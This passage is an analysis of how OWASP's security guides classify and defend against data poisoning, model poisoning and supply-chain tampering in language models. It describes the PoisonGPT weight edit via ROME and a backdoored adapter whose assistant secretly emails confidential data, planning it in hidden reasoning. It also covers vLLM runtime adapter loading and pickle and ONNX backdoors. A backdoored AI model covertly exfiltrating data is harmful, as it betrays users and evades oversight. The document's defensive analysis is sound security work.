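The second scenario brings ML06 much closer to the LLM list's Supply Chain entry. However, the danger is the code that comes with the model, not a change in the model's answers, and the new controls concern the security of the surrounding software. OWASP also changed the scores without making them clearer. Exploitability fell from 5 to 4 but is still labelled "easy", although the v0.3 entry on model theft labels a 4 on the same scale "moderate". OWASP did not make a similar revision to ML10. The translation, OWASP's *ML10:2023 モデルポイズニング (Model Poisoning)*, has the same definition, controls and scores as v0.3.

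OWASP still describes the list as a frequently modified draft, but the available dates suggest slower progress. The front page of the project's wiki, which Singh last edited on 24 August 2023, already described the list as a draft (OWASP, 2023). In May 2024, *A Practical Approach to OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10* still used v0.3 to demonstrate each vulnerability (Nagarjun, 2024). OWASP revised ML06 after v0.3, but the revision has no date.

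Draft v0.3 also looks unfinished. Its reference sections are empty, and its glossary has letter headings but no definitions. OWASP classes the project as an Incubator, its category for early-stage projects. By contrast, the AI Exchange and the project that produces the LLM list both became OWASP Flagship projects in March 2025.

### How the AI Exchange divides poisoning

Van der Veer started the AI Exchange in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", and it was renamed a year later. According to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, it has more than 300 pages and over 170 authors, and covers every kind of AI. Its contributors also supply text for international standards, including 70 pages for ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security. OWASP contrasts this coverage with a top 10, "which is more for awareness".

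In an early version, OWASP explained that it sorted threats by attack surface (how and where an attack takes place) rather than by impact. Model theft therefore appeared three times, because an attacker could copy the weights from a live system, take them from the developers' computers, or reconstruct the model by studying its answers. The harm is similar in each case, but the company needs a different defense, and OWASP wanted to link each threat to its controls.

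Poisoning is organized the same way. The table compares the 2024 and 2026 versions of OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*.

| Subject | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 3.1 Broad model poisoning development-time | The same |
| Tampering with data | 3.1.1 Data poisoning | The same |
| Tampering with the model, or with the code and settings that produce it | 3.1.2 Development-time model poisoning | 3.1.2 Direct development-time model poisoning |
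| A tampered model from a supplier | 3.1.3 Transfer learning attack | 3.1.3 Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Explanation of backdoors | Under the whole group | Under data poisoning |

The new title of 3.1.3 is an improvement. In 2024, OWASP used "transfer learning attack" even for a company that downloaded a tampered model and ran it without training it further. In the 2026 version, OWASP reserves the phrase for cases where someone trains the supplied model further. ML07 thus corresponds to one kind of supply-chain poisoning, which is close to how van der Veer understood it in 2023.

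Moving the explanation of backdoors was less helpful. OWASP now presents "backdoor" as another name for targeted data poisoning, which makes the model respond badly to specific inputs. Sabotage, by contrast, affects ordinary inputs and is easier to detect. But an attacker can also create a backdoor by editing weights, and a reader who takes the new definition literally would check only the data. OWASP does acknowledge elsewhere on the page that backdoors in agents can come from any of the three kinds of poisoning.

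### Why the AI Exchange's divisions are useful

The three headings are useful because each comes with its own controls. For data poisoning, OWASP recommends looking for unusual training examples, adding more clean data, and distorting untrusted data with noise so that the model can't learn a trigger. None of these would stop someone who edits the weights. For direct model poisoning, OWASP recommends protecting the development environment, limiting who can access the weights, and repeatedly checking the model's performance.

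The advice on distortion also shows why the attacker's location matters. Adding noise to the training data may spoil a trigger that came in with an outside dataset, but it doesn't help if the attacker can access the data afterwards. OWASP therefore suggests training the model in a separate, trusted environment and adding the noise there, so that it also works against poisoning elsewhere in the company.

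A company that obtains a finished model has fewer options. OWASP explains that someone would have had to protect the weights at the time of the tampering, while the supplier still had the model. The company can check the supplier, limit the damage the model could do, and try to remove hidden behavior by further training or by pruning (deleting parts of the model that aren't needed for its main job).

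OWASP suggests that adding more clean data can "outnumber" the poisoned examples. That may help small models, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it gives language models little protection.

OWASP also describes a repair method called selective amnesia. The developer first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, and then retrains it on the task. The method needs only about 0.1% as much data as the original training, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. Digit recognition is a weak guide to LLMs, which have no single task that a developer could restore so easily. Hubinger's team found that backdoors in language models survived standard safety training, although that training wasn't designed to make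 a model forget.

The AI Exchange is most useful for a threat that the LLM list neglects, an employee editing the company's own model. OWASP advises recording a checksum, which serves the same purpose as a hash, of the approved weights after training, then checking the weights against it before the model goes live and at every update. For an agent's prompts and settings, OWASP also recommends that different people write, review and release changes. A company could do the same for weights, which would make it harder for one employee to alter both the weights and the recorded checksum.

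Even with 300 pages, the headings overlap. OWASP lists several routes for data poisoning, and one of them, a supplier's poisoned data that reaches the company inside a finished model, is also supply-chain model poisoning. OWASP now counts a company's own departments as possible suppliers, so a model that one team tampers with and another team uses could fall under 3.1.2 or 3.1.3. Direct model poisoning now also includes harmful code that runs when someone opens a model file, even if the model's answers don't change.

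These overlaps do less harm than similar ones in the ML list because OWASP repeats the shared controls under each heading. A reader who looks under the wrong heading will still find advice on securing the supply chain and limiting the effects of bad behavior.

### What accounts for the difference?

The limit of ten entries partly explains the difference. A separate entry for model poisoning in the LLM list would probably have displaced another risk, whereas the AI Exchange has no such limit. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because the ML list also has only ten entries and half of them cover tampering. OWASP had more room in the ML list because it has no entries on prompt injection or Excessive Agency.

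A second likely reason is that the guides serve people who do different work, though this is an inference. OWASP wrote the ML list partly for machine-learning engineers and operators, many of whom train their own models. They can inspect the data, protect the training process and record hashes of the finished weights, so they have reason to consider each threat separately. For the LLM list, OWASP notes that building an LLM "often depends on third-party models". A company that receives a finished model usually can't tell data poisoning from model poisoning, so it has less use for separate entries.

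The early version of the AI Exchange supports this explanation. OWASP told readers who neither trained nor fine-tuned a model that some threats were the model maker's responsibility, but warned that these readers would still suffer if someone had manipulated the model. It also said that starting from a pre-trained model is especially common in generative AI, which increases the risk of getting a tampered one.

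However, many organizations do more than one kind of work. In the current overview, OWASP distinguishes companies that use a hosted model, run a model built by someone else, or train or adapt their own. Each of these gives the company more to protect than the one before, and a single product can combine all three. OWASP therefore recommends recording who is responsible for each component. The delivery company might use a hosted chatbot for customers, a downloaded model to sort email and its own model to plan routes. It would need the AI Exchange's separate advice on data and weights for the route planner, but would depend largely on the supplier's assurances for the chatbot.

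The third reason, which applies only to the ML list, is that nobody finished editing it. Sagar Bhure and Singh contributed the initial version, and van der Veer questioned some of its distinctions within months of starting the AI Exchange. Draft v0.3 kept model skewing separate from data poisoning and left training data in the model-poisoning scenario. The contributors may have considered and rejected these objections, but the empty glossary and partial revisions make unfinished editing more likely.

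## Where does each list send a team that faces a particular attack?

Under the 2025 LLM list, only two of the six attacks compared here fit a single entry. Both involve tampering with training data, which OWASP has treated as poisoning in every edition. The other four involve a downloaded component or a document database. Each of these fits two entries, and the one with the more obvious title isn't always the more useful.

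### Six attacks in five guides

Small changes to an attack can change where it belongs, so each of the six needs a narrow definition:

1. Poisoned web pages: an attacker plants false pages on the public web, and a developer collects them for pre-training.
2. Poisoned fine-tuning examples: an employee doctors the data that a company uses to fine-tune its own model.
3. Edited weights: an attacker changes the weights of a public model and republishes it on a hub, where a company downloads it.
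4. Malicious adapter: a company downloads an adapter with a backdoor and adds it to a sound model.
5. Harmful model file: a company downloads a file that runs harmful code when someone loads it, although the model's answers are normal.
6. False document: an attacker adds a page with a false statement, but no instructions, to the database that an application searches.

In the table, E (explicit) means that OWASP names this kind of tampering in the entry or gives a matching example. R (reading) means that the entry's title or definition could reasonably cover the attack, but OWASP doesn't mention it there. For the 2026 edition, E means that the attack appears under that entry in either Respan's guide to the list or *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide by HackerDNA, a company that teaches hacking. "Poisoning" stands for Training Data Poisoning in 2023 and Data and Model Poisoning after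 that.

| Attack | 2023 LLM list | 2025 LLM list | 2026 LLM list | ML list | AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages | Poisoning (E) | Poisoning (E) | Poisoning (E) | ML02 Data Poisoning (E) | Data poisoning (E) |
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Poisoning (E) | Poisoning (E) | Poisoning (E) | ML02 Data Poisoning (E) | Data poisoning (E) |
| Edited weights | Supply Chain (E) | Supply Chain (E); Poisoning (R) | Supply Chain (E); Poisoning (E) | ML06 Supply Chain (E); ML10 Model Poisoning (E) | Supply-chain model poisoning (E) |
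| Malicious adapter | Supply Chain (R) | Supply Chain (E); Poisoning (R) | Supply Chain (E); Poisoning (R) | ML06 Supply Chain (R); ML07 Transfer Learning (R) | Supply-chain model poisoning (E) |
| Harmful model file | Supply Chain (R) | Supply Chain (E); Poisoning (E) | Supply Chain (E) | ML06 Supply Chain (E) | Direct model poisoning (E); supply-chain model poisoning (R) |
| False document | Poisoning (R) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (E); Poisoning (R) | Poisoning (E); Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (R) | None (R) | Data poisoning (E); augmentation data manipulation (E) |

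Some cells in the ML column were hard to decide. ML06 explicitly covers the harmful model file only in OWASP's later revision. ML10 could arguably cover the adapter too, but an adapter doesn't change the base model's weights. The false document might count as manipulated input under ML01, though OWASP's examples are altered images and network traffic.

The next table shows the counts. An attack has one clear home if only one entry fits and the fit is explicit. It has no clear home if no entry fits, or if the only fit depends on interpretation.

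| Guide | One clear home | Two possible homes | No clear home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 LLM list | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 LLM list | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 LLM list | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ML list | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Exchange | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The six chosen cases illustrate how the guides work, but they are not a basis for general conclusions about how the guides handle attacks. Four of the six fall near a boundary between entries, and a set made up mostly of insider attacks on training data would have a smaller share of such cases.

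The count also depends on how the entries are read. If only explicit matches counted, five of the six attacks would fall under exactly one entry in the 2025 list, compared with three in the 2023 list, so OWASP's text became more specific between the two editions. Much of the apparent overlap comes from the word "model" in the title of the new poisoning entry, which suggests that the entry covers edited weights and adapters, even though OWASP discusses both under Supply Chain.

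### Doctored training data

The two training-data attacks are easy to look up. If an employee doctors the fine-tuning examples, the 2025 poisoning entry has the advice the team needs, which is to keep versions of the dataset and compare them. The AI Exchange has more detail. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends storing a hash of each piece of data and checking the hashes regularly. It also suggests two thresholds for unusual examples, one for discarding those that differ strongly from the rest and a lower one for having someone investigate those that differ moderately.

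Supply Chain would add little here, because no supplier is involved. But if the delivery company downloads a finished model whose developer unknowingly collected the poisoned web pages, it needs Supply Chain as well. The attack on the developer is the same, but the company has no dataset to check. The AI Exchange also covers this case in two places. The first row of the table is therefore too optimistic for the many companies that download their models.

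### PoisonGPT: edited weights on a model hub

Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT* (2023) is the best-known example of the third attack. The company changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it answered "Yuri Gagarin" when asked who first landed on the moon. Mithril then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's account name with one letter removed.

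Mithril used a method called ROME, short for rank-one model editing, which changes a stored fact without retraining the model. ROME picks one table of weights, $W$, that helps the model recall facts about a subject, and adds a small correction to it. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the model, the edited table $W'$ produces

$$W'x = Wx + u\,(v \cdot x)$$

The list $v$ makes $v \cdot x$ large when the text is about the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise. The list $u$ contains the change that replaces the old answer with the new one. On unrelated text, the added term is close to zero, so the model behaves much as before. Mathematically, this is a rank-1 LoRA adapter, except that Mithril wrote the change into the model's own weights.

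Mithril compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and found a difference of only 0.1% in accuracy. This is unsurprising, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing. A history quiz might not have been much better at detecting the edit. If it had 1,000 questions and only one was about the moon landing, the edit would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Mithril had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a tool to prove where models came from, but that doesn't affect this calculation.

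Suppose the delivery company puts this model in its customer chatbot and later learns that someone edited the weights. An analyst who consults the 2025 LLM list will probably open Data and Model Poisoning first, because an edited model sounds like a poisoned one. Most of the controls there won't help, because the company can't compare versions of a dataset it has never seen or monitor the loss in a training run that ended before it downloaded the model.

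Two of OWASP's suggestions do apply: checking the model's answers against trusted sources and running practice attacks on it. Either could expose the false answer, but only if somebody asked about the moon landing. PoisonGPT appears in the entry only as a link in the reading list.

The material OWASP wrote for this case is under Supply Chain. That entry describes PoisonGPT in a scenario called "Direct Tampering", mentions ROME, and gives advice on signatures and hashes. An analyst who read only the poisoning entry would miss all of this, but one who started with Supply Chain would mainly miss the advice to check answers against trusted sources.

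The 2023 titles were less misleading for this attack, because a team with an edited model would naturally have looked under Supply Chain rather than Training Data Poisoning. For 2026, HackerDNA describes poisoning as the corruption of "data or model artifacts", so the poisoning entry fits this attack better than it did before. But Respan still discusses signatures and hashes under Supply Chain.

Those checks expose the edit only if the company compares its file with EleutherAI's original. A hash from the impostor's page would have matched the edited file, so someone still has to notice the missing letter in the impostor's name.

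The company also needs to check the files that come with the weights, such as the model's settings and the code that runs it. OWASP points out in the AI Exchange that a change to any of these files could cause harm.

### A backdoored adapter in a safe file format

In September 2026 Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, reproduced an experiment by the security company Origin. In the scenario, a pharmaceutical researcher uses an assistant that combines a sound public model with a backdoored adapter for drug-discovery work. When a conversation includes confidential research data, the assistant emails the data to an outside address and then answers the question as usual.

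The adapter took up 35 MB and held 8.8 million weights, while the base model took up about 1 GB and held half a billion. Training took about six and a half minutes on a single graphics card. Of the 270 training examples, 130 taught the model to steal data and 140 taught it ordinary behavior, such as sending legitimate emails to colleagues. Red Hat considers the ordinary examples as important as the malicious ones, because an assistant that could no longer send normal emails would have attracted attention.

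Red Hat tried four requests, first on the base model and then with the adapter. The base model handled all four properly. With the adapter, the assistant still sent an ordinary email to a colleague and answered a public question about pharmacology, but it secretly forwarded the confidential data in the other two requests. The data was invented, and the "email" went only to a file on the test computer.

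The comparison is good evidence that the adapter caused the theft, but four requests are too few to show how reliable the backdoor is. A backdoor that worked only half the time would still succeed twice in a row in a quarter of such tests.

The adapter was in the Safetensors format, which SC Media describes as safer than pickle. That didn't help here because the adapter contained no harmful code, only numbers that changed how the model used an email tool it was supposed to have. A malware scan would have found nothing. The company also had no clean version to compare the adapter with, and the change in the model's behavior wasn't suspicious in itself because adapters are meant to change behavior.

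Red Hat concludes that examining the file without running the model can't reveal this kind of backdoor. Tools that run the model might have a better chance, but the trigger here, like some of those in the *ToxScreen* tests, was a subject rather than a fixed phrase.

An analyst who knew only that confidential data had leaked would probably start with Sensitive Information Disclosure. Once someone traced the leak to the adapter, Supply Chain would be the obvious entry in the 2025 list, because it covers LoRA adapters by name. The component inventory may be the first of that entry's controls to apply. SC Media notes that organizations often don't know which adapter they are loading, who created it or whether anybody tested it. Testing the assistant in its intended use could also have exposed the theft if the testers had included fake confidential data and checked where the emails went.

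However, the analyst could be misled by an OWASP scenario in which an attacker alters an adapter to include "hidden vulnerabilities and malicious code". A team that took this literally might scan the adapter for code, find none and approve it. The poisoning entry describes the danger better because it explains triggers. An analyst who hadn't read that explanation might give too much weight to the two requests that the assistant handled correctly.

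Starting with the poisoning entry would be worse, because OWASP doesn't mention adapters there and the controls on training data would require the attacker's 270 examples, which the victim never receives.

The most direct remedy is to limit whom the assistant can email, but neither entry includes it because it belongs under Excessive Agency. Red Hat argues that network rules would block the theft, but the sample rule in its guide controls who can send requests to the model, not where the assistant can send email. Even a rule on outgoing traffic might not stop a message sent through the company's own mail system, whereas a list of approved recipients would.

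Keeping logs would also help. The assistant stated its plan to steal the data in reasoning that the chat software hid from the user. Anyone who reviewed that reasoning, or the record of emails sent, could have caught it.

Red Hat also describes a version of the attack that doesn't need a dishonest supplier. vLLM, a program for running language models, has a setting that lets anyone who can reach the server add an adapter while the model is running. The setting is off by default, and the source code includes a warning to use it only for local development, but Red Hat reports that it is sometimes turned on in live systems. An attacker could then add an adapter, use it and remove it, and a later check would find only the sound base model.

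OWASP named vLLM in its 2025 warning about adapters on running models. But a company that vetted every supplier would still be exposed to this version of the attack, because the attacker exploits the company's own server settings.

### A model file that runs code

Scanning a model file could find harmful code in it, but testing the model's answers would not, because the answers are normal. A team that downloads models needs both checks, since a file scan would not catch a problem with the answers themselves.

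In the 2025 list, the warning about pickle files is in the poisoning entry, but the controls that would help are under Supply Chain. For 2026, HackerDNA describes pickle files under Supply Chain rather than poisoning, which puts the warning next to the controls.

HackerDNA also reports OWASP's caution that safer formats reduce the risk but don't remove it. Its example is ONNX, a format that stores the sequence of calculations a model performs as well as the weights. An attacker can hide a backdoor in that sequence. In Red Hat's adapter, the backdoor was in the weights instead. Both examples show why a team shouldn't approve a model just because of its file type.

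The AI Exchange has the most practical advice. OWASP suggests checking the model file's format, scanning the file for instructions that start programs or open other files, and listing the model's layers without loading it. The team can then run the model in an isolated environment and watch for unexpected network connections. The attack fits two headings in the AI Exchange, but OWASP links to this advice from both, so a team can find it from either one.

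### A false document in a retrieval database

If someone plants a false refund policy in the delivery company's document store, the team could plausibly start with either Data and Model Poisoning or Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in the 2025 list. The first has useful advice on tracking where data came from, but the second deals directly with retrieval.

In the 2026 edition, the poisoning entry is a stronger candidate for a false document. Respan and HackerDNA both list retrieval among the places where poisoning can happen. Invicti reports that the scope of the vector entry hasn't changed, so the document should still fit there too.

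But many of the attacks in the vector entry involve the search itself. In HackerDNA's main example, a search that covers every customer's documents reveals something about one customer's files to another, even though no document contains anything malicious. An analyst who read only that entry might concentrate on who can read the documents and neglect who can change them. HackerDNA covers this gap by advising testers to list everything that reaches the model, then check which items an outsider could write to.

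The ML list has no obvious entry for this attack. The AI Exchange puts it under two headings, but OWASP gives a simple rule for both. The documents an application retrieves control what the model does, just as training data does, so the same security controls apply. For the delivery company, that would mean restricting who can edit the refund policy, recording a hash of the approved version, and checking it regularly.

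## What did the regrouping make easier or harder for security teams?

The title Data and Model Poisoning gives a team a sensible place to start when a model misbehaves and nobody knows why. The next step is harder because OWASP put the checks for altered model files under Supply Chain. Renumbering has also caused trouble, because "LLM04" has meant a different risk in each edition of the LLM list.

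### Arguments for and against a joint entry

The best argument for a joint entry is that the victim often can't tell what the attacker altered. When the delivery company's model approves refunds for anyone who writes "blue harbor invoice", the company's only evidence is the model's weights and the missing money. If data and weights had separate entries, an analyst would have to guess which one applied. Sonatype, which sells tools for checking software components, reads the 2025 entry as covering both malicious training data and altered weights.

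But the company eventually has to find out whether someone doctored the data or edited the weights. An investigator needs dated copies of the dataset and a record of who changed them to show that the data was doctored, and a hash or signature from before the edit to show that the weights were changed.

The repair also depends on whether someone tampered with the weights or the training data. Suppose the company trains its own model in February, records a hash of the weights on 1 March and discovers a backdoor in April. If an employee edited the weights on 10 March, the hash no longer matches, and restoring the 1 March file removes the backdoor. If the employee tampered with the training data in January, the hash still matches, but the 1 March file already contains the backdoor, so the company has to clean the data and train again.

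A merged entry could list both kinds of evidence side by side, but OWASP left hashes and signatures for models out of LLM04:2025. The fault is more in the entry's contents than in the grouping, and one extra control would largely fix it.

Some measures help against both threats, including practice attacks and limits on what a model can do. SC Media recommends another, a single signed inventory of every model, adapter and training file in use. However, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the inventory, so staff still have to check the datasets and the model files in different ways.

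In many companies, data engineers look after the training data, while someone else buys or downloads models. CrowdStrike, a security company, argues that no single team is responsible for LLM risk any more, and that OWASP's list gives engineers, product teams and compliance staff a shared structure. This supports broad headings, but when two teams share an entry, it can easily happen that neither takes responsibility for it.

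A company can avoid this by assigning an owner to each control rather than to each entry. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* makes that easier in its guide by labeling mitigations "Buy", "Build" or "Both". The 2025 LLM list has no such labels. Adding them would probably help its readers more than another change of title.

The other two arguments for the merger are weaker. One is that it gave backdoors a named place, but the 2023 entry already named them, and the fuller explanation in the 2025 list would have fit under the old title. Not everyone looks for backdoors under poisoning, either. Tenable discusses a backdoor in a coding assistant's training data under Sensitive Information Disclosure, because the attacker would aim to expose a company's code.

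The new title saved a place only in comparison with a longer list that OWASP never proposed, because there was no Model Poisoning entry to absorb. This weakens the last argument for the regrouping, that a list of ten needs the space. Merging poisoning with Supply Chain would have freed a place. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), groups the subjects this way, treating data, infrastructure, models and applications as parts of one supply chain. With a single entry, an analyst with an edited model from a hub would have found all the advice in one place. But few people would look under "Supply Chain" for advice on an employee who doctors the company's own data.

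On balance, the joint title is a reasonable label for a problem before anyone has diagnosed it. But OWASP made a mistake by widening the title without moving or repeating the controls needed to cover the wider scope.

### What each kind of team can do

How much this matters depends on how a team gets its model. The table uses the entries' titles, which are the same in the 2025 and 2026 editions. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers and answers requests over the internet.

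| Team | Tampering entry to read first | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Data and Model Poisoning | Dataset versions, access records, training loss, a hash of the finished weights | Every document in a very large public dataset |
| Fine-tunes a downloaded model | Supply Chain, then Data and Model Poisoning | The publisher, signatures, the model file, its own data, behavior before and after fine-tuning | How the publisher trained the model |
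| Calls a hosted model | Supply Chain | The contract, the model version, changes in behavior, its own documents and permissions | The weights and the training data |

A team that trains its own model can carry out nearly all the controls in the poisoning entry. Promptfoo also recommends restricting who can change the training data or start a training run, logging what they do, and reviewing their access regularly, for example every quarter. If the team applies the same rules to its storage for finished weights and records a hash of them there, it also has some protection against an employee who edits the model.

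This team may also be a supplier to others. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has written advice on controls for model providers. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as an organization that develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and distributes the result is therefore both a customer and a provider.

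A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model should check the publisher, the signature and the file before it starts, because further training may not remove a backdoor. It should also keep an untouched copy of the download and run the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning.

Comparing a model's behavior before and after fine-tuning can mislead a team about the source of a problem. Fine-tuning on clean data can bring out a backdoor that was already in the model, as it did for Hu and colleagues. A team that sees bad behavior only after fine-tuning is likely to suspect its own data, and could spend a long time searching a clean dataset.

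Many teams also buy the data they use for fine-tuning. *Poisoning the well*, a talk about AI governance, describes a bank that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about compliance. A compromised vendor supplied the data, and 3% of it is bad, including a false claim that transfers under $10,000 are exempt from customer identity checks. Employees trust the model's answers and break the law. The bank needs the poisoning entry for the data and the Supply Chain entry for the vendor.

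Reading a random sample would probably catch this attack. If 3% of the examples are false, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

provided the reader knows the rules well enough to spot it. The same method is poor at finding a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed at most 90 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, and a sample of 100 would have about a 9% chance of including one of those.

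A team that calls a hosted model can do much less about either entry, because it has no weights to hash and no training run to monitor. It can read the supplier's terms, ask for notice of changes, and request a version of the model that won't change, if the supplier offers one. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) warns that a provider may change a model, or the hidden instructions that guide it, without telling customers. Even when such a change isn't an attack, it can look like one to customers.

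The team can keep a fixed set of test questions and rerun it regularly. FINOS notes that a model may answer the same question differently each time, even when nobody has changed it, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of a change. If a model normally gets a question right 95% of the time, one wrong answer in 20 tries is to be expected. Six wrong answers would happen by chance only about three times in 10,000, and would justify contacting the supplier.

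None of this would reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Limiting what the application can do with the model's answers is the most effective protection for a hosted model, so this team should read the Excessive Agency entry soon after the Supply Chain entry. The team is still responsible for the documents the application searches, so it should also control who can edit them.

### What the entry numbers mean now

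Teams often record a risk by its number, but every number from LLM03 to LLM10 has had a different title in each edition. The table shows the three numbers that have been used for poisoning or supply-chain risks.

| Number | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
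| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |

OWASP now puts the year in the identifier, as in LLM04:2025, so the full identifier shows which edition of the list it refers to. Many older pages leave out the year.

In September 2026, CrowdStrike still had a guide online that used the 2023 numbers. The company says it kept OWASP's names in the headings so that teams could map the material to their controls and risk registers (lists of risks and who handles them). The guide labels the list as version 1.1 but doesn't mention the two newer editions. If a team copied "LLM03" from this page into its register to mean poisoned training data, a colleague using the 2026 edition would read it as a model with too much power to act.

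In June 2026, OWASP still had its 2023 page on Supply Chain Vulnerabilities online. Keeping old pages available is sensible because old reports refer to them, but this one lists the other 2023 entries under the heading "LLM Top 10", with no year. Someone who arrives from a search engine could easily mistake it for the current list.

Even careful writers can get the numbers wrong. F5's *AI Security*, a series of articles on the networking company's community site, began with the 2023 edition and switched to the 2025 edition partway through. The text of its article on supply-chain attacks correctly gives the old and new numbers as LLM05 and LLM03, but the title has "LLM06/02", the pair for Sensitive Information Disclosure.

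Identifiers can still cause confusion when they include the year. Version 3 of the FINOS framework, dated 26 October 2026, links one risk to LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency and another, on malicious add-ons for AI agents, to LLM03:2025 Supply Chain and LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency. Each link is correct, but a bank that searches the framework for "LLM03" gets two unrelated risks, and one that searches for "LLM06" misses some of the links to Excessive Agency.

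Software that looks up risks by number can hide a change in the numbering. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, which matches OWASP's risks to other frameworks, offers a package that programmers can query with a bare number such as "LLM01". In April 2026 it used the 2025 list. If the maintainers switch to the 2026 list and keep the same commands, a company's script that looks up LLM04 will start to get Supply Chain instead of poisoning, with no error message. It is safest to store the title, number and year together and search by title.

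The 2026 edition partly addresses the problem of outdated cross-references. According to Invicti, OWASP replaced the framework links in each entry with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and states which version of each it used. This keeps OWASP's own references accurate but can't correct references to OWASP in other documents.

### How frameworks and tools took up the grouping

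OWASP combined the two kinds of poisoning, but FINOS lists them as separate risks, Tampering With the Foundational Model (008) and Data Poisoning (009). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on, and financial companies often get one from a supplier. The FINOS division therefore roughly separates the model, which the supplier controls, from the data, which the company controls.

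The FINOS AI Governance Framework has drawn on OWASP's LLM and ML lists from the start. *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) named them among seven outside references, and FINOS's *Regulatory References* now also includes the Agentic Top 10. But FINOS used only part of the ML list. As of July 2026, before version 3, it had links for Data Poisoning (ML02), supply-chain attacks (ML06), Transfer Learning Attack (ML07) and Output Integrity Attack (ML09). It had none for Model Skewing (ML08) or for Model Poisoning (ML10), the entry that best fits the framework's own risk about tampering with models.

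OWASP's own crosswalk has a similar gap. In April 2026, Guilherme Junior mapped 41 risks from three lists: the 2025 LLM list, the Agentic Top 10 and a list of 21 data security risks. The ML list was not one of them, although the project already covered 20 outside frameworks. By September, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) had grown to 25 frameworks and 51 risks from four lists. The ten extra risks are unlikely to be the ML list, because OWASP describes the contents as LLM, agentic AI and data security risks. The ML list is also not among the nine frameworks in the 2026 edition's appendix. Someone who starts from the LLM list and follows OWASP's own mappings could therefore easily miss ML10.

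Companies that make testing tools were more willing to accept the joint heading, and some added detail under it. Promptfoo's guide to data poisoning covers training data, retrieved documents and downloaded models, with checks for each. It recommends confirming that a downloaded model has passed Hugging Face's scans for malware and harmful pickle code, then running practice attacks on the model before using it. Reading this guide alone would prepare an analyst for a bad download better than reading only OWASP's entry.

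Tests are easier to write for some risks than others. In April, the crosswalk's file list included a garak test for LLM04:2025 but none for Supply Chain. Garak is an open-source program that sends trial prompts to a model. The list may have been incomplete, because the project gave conflicting totals for its garak tests. Such a gap would make practical sense, though, since no prompt can reveal whether an impostor published the model. A team that judged its progress by automated tests could therefore neglect Supply Chain, and passing the LLM04 test would still be weak evidence that a model had no unknown trigger.

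Tools that detect attacks use different categories again. Agent Threat Rules, a free collection of detection rules that Cisco and Microsoft both use in their products, has ten categories and separates data poisoning from model security. FINOS calls its mapping to these rules "one-way and lossy", because a rule may cover something close to a control's purpose without being equivalent to it. The same caution applies to any table that matches OWASP's entries to another framework. A link means that two documents cover related problems, and a company can't assume that meeting one requirement satisfies the other.

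### Evidence on how people use the lists

These frameworks, guides and tools include no measurement of how the regrouping affected their users. OWASP can count downloads and more than 30,000 LinkedIn members, but neither figure shows whether teams found the right control faster in 2025 than in 2023.

Limited evidence suggests that people classify the same attack differently. *Poisoning the well* classifies a bank's poisoned dataset under the FINOS risk Data Quality & Drift, even though FINOS also has a risk called Data Poisoning. Tenable classified a backdoor as Sensitive Information Disclosure. Both choices are defensible, and two cases are too few to show how common such differences are.

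Researchers could measure this with a standard statistic called kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two analysts each sort 30 tampering incidents into Supply Chain or Data and Model Poisoning, and each puts half under each heading. They would agree on about 15 by chance. If they agree on 21 (70%), kappa is 0.4, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

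The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* suggests that a well-chosen sample of 20 to 30 controls is enough for a reliable kappa when checking AI-written mappings. That is too few for comparing two editions of a list. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.73, so the analysts' agreement could be anywhere from barely better than chance to strong. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side of the estimate would take about 320 incidents. OWASP sorted far more than that for the 2026 edition, though it would first have to pick out the incidents that involve tampering.

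A fair test would give the analysts only what a victim knows at the start, such as unexplained refunds, and would have separate groups use the 2023 and 2025 editions. It should also record which control each analyst chose, because two analysts can agree that an edited model belongs under Data and Model Poisoning and still both choose the wrong control, such as comparing versions of a dataset that nobody changed.
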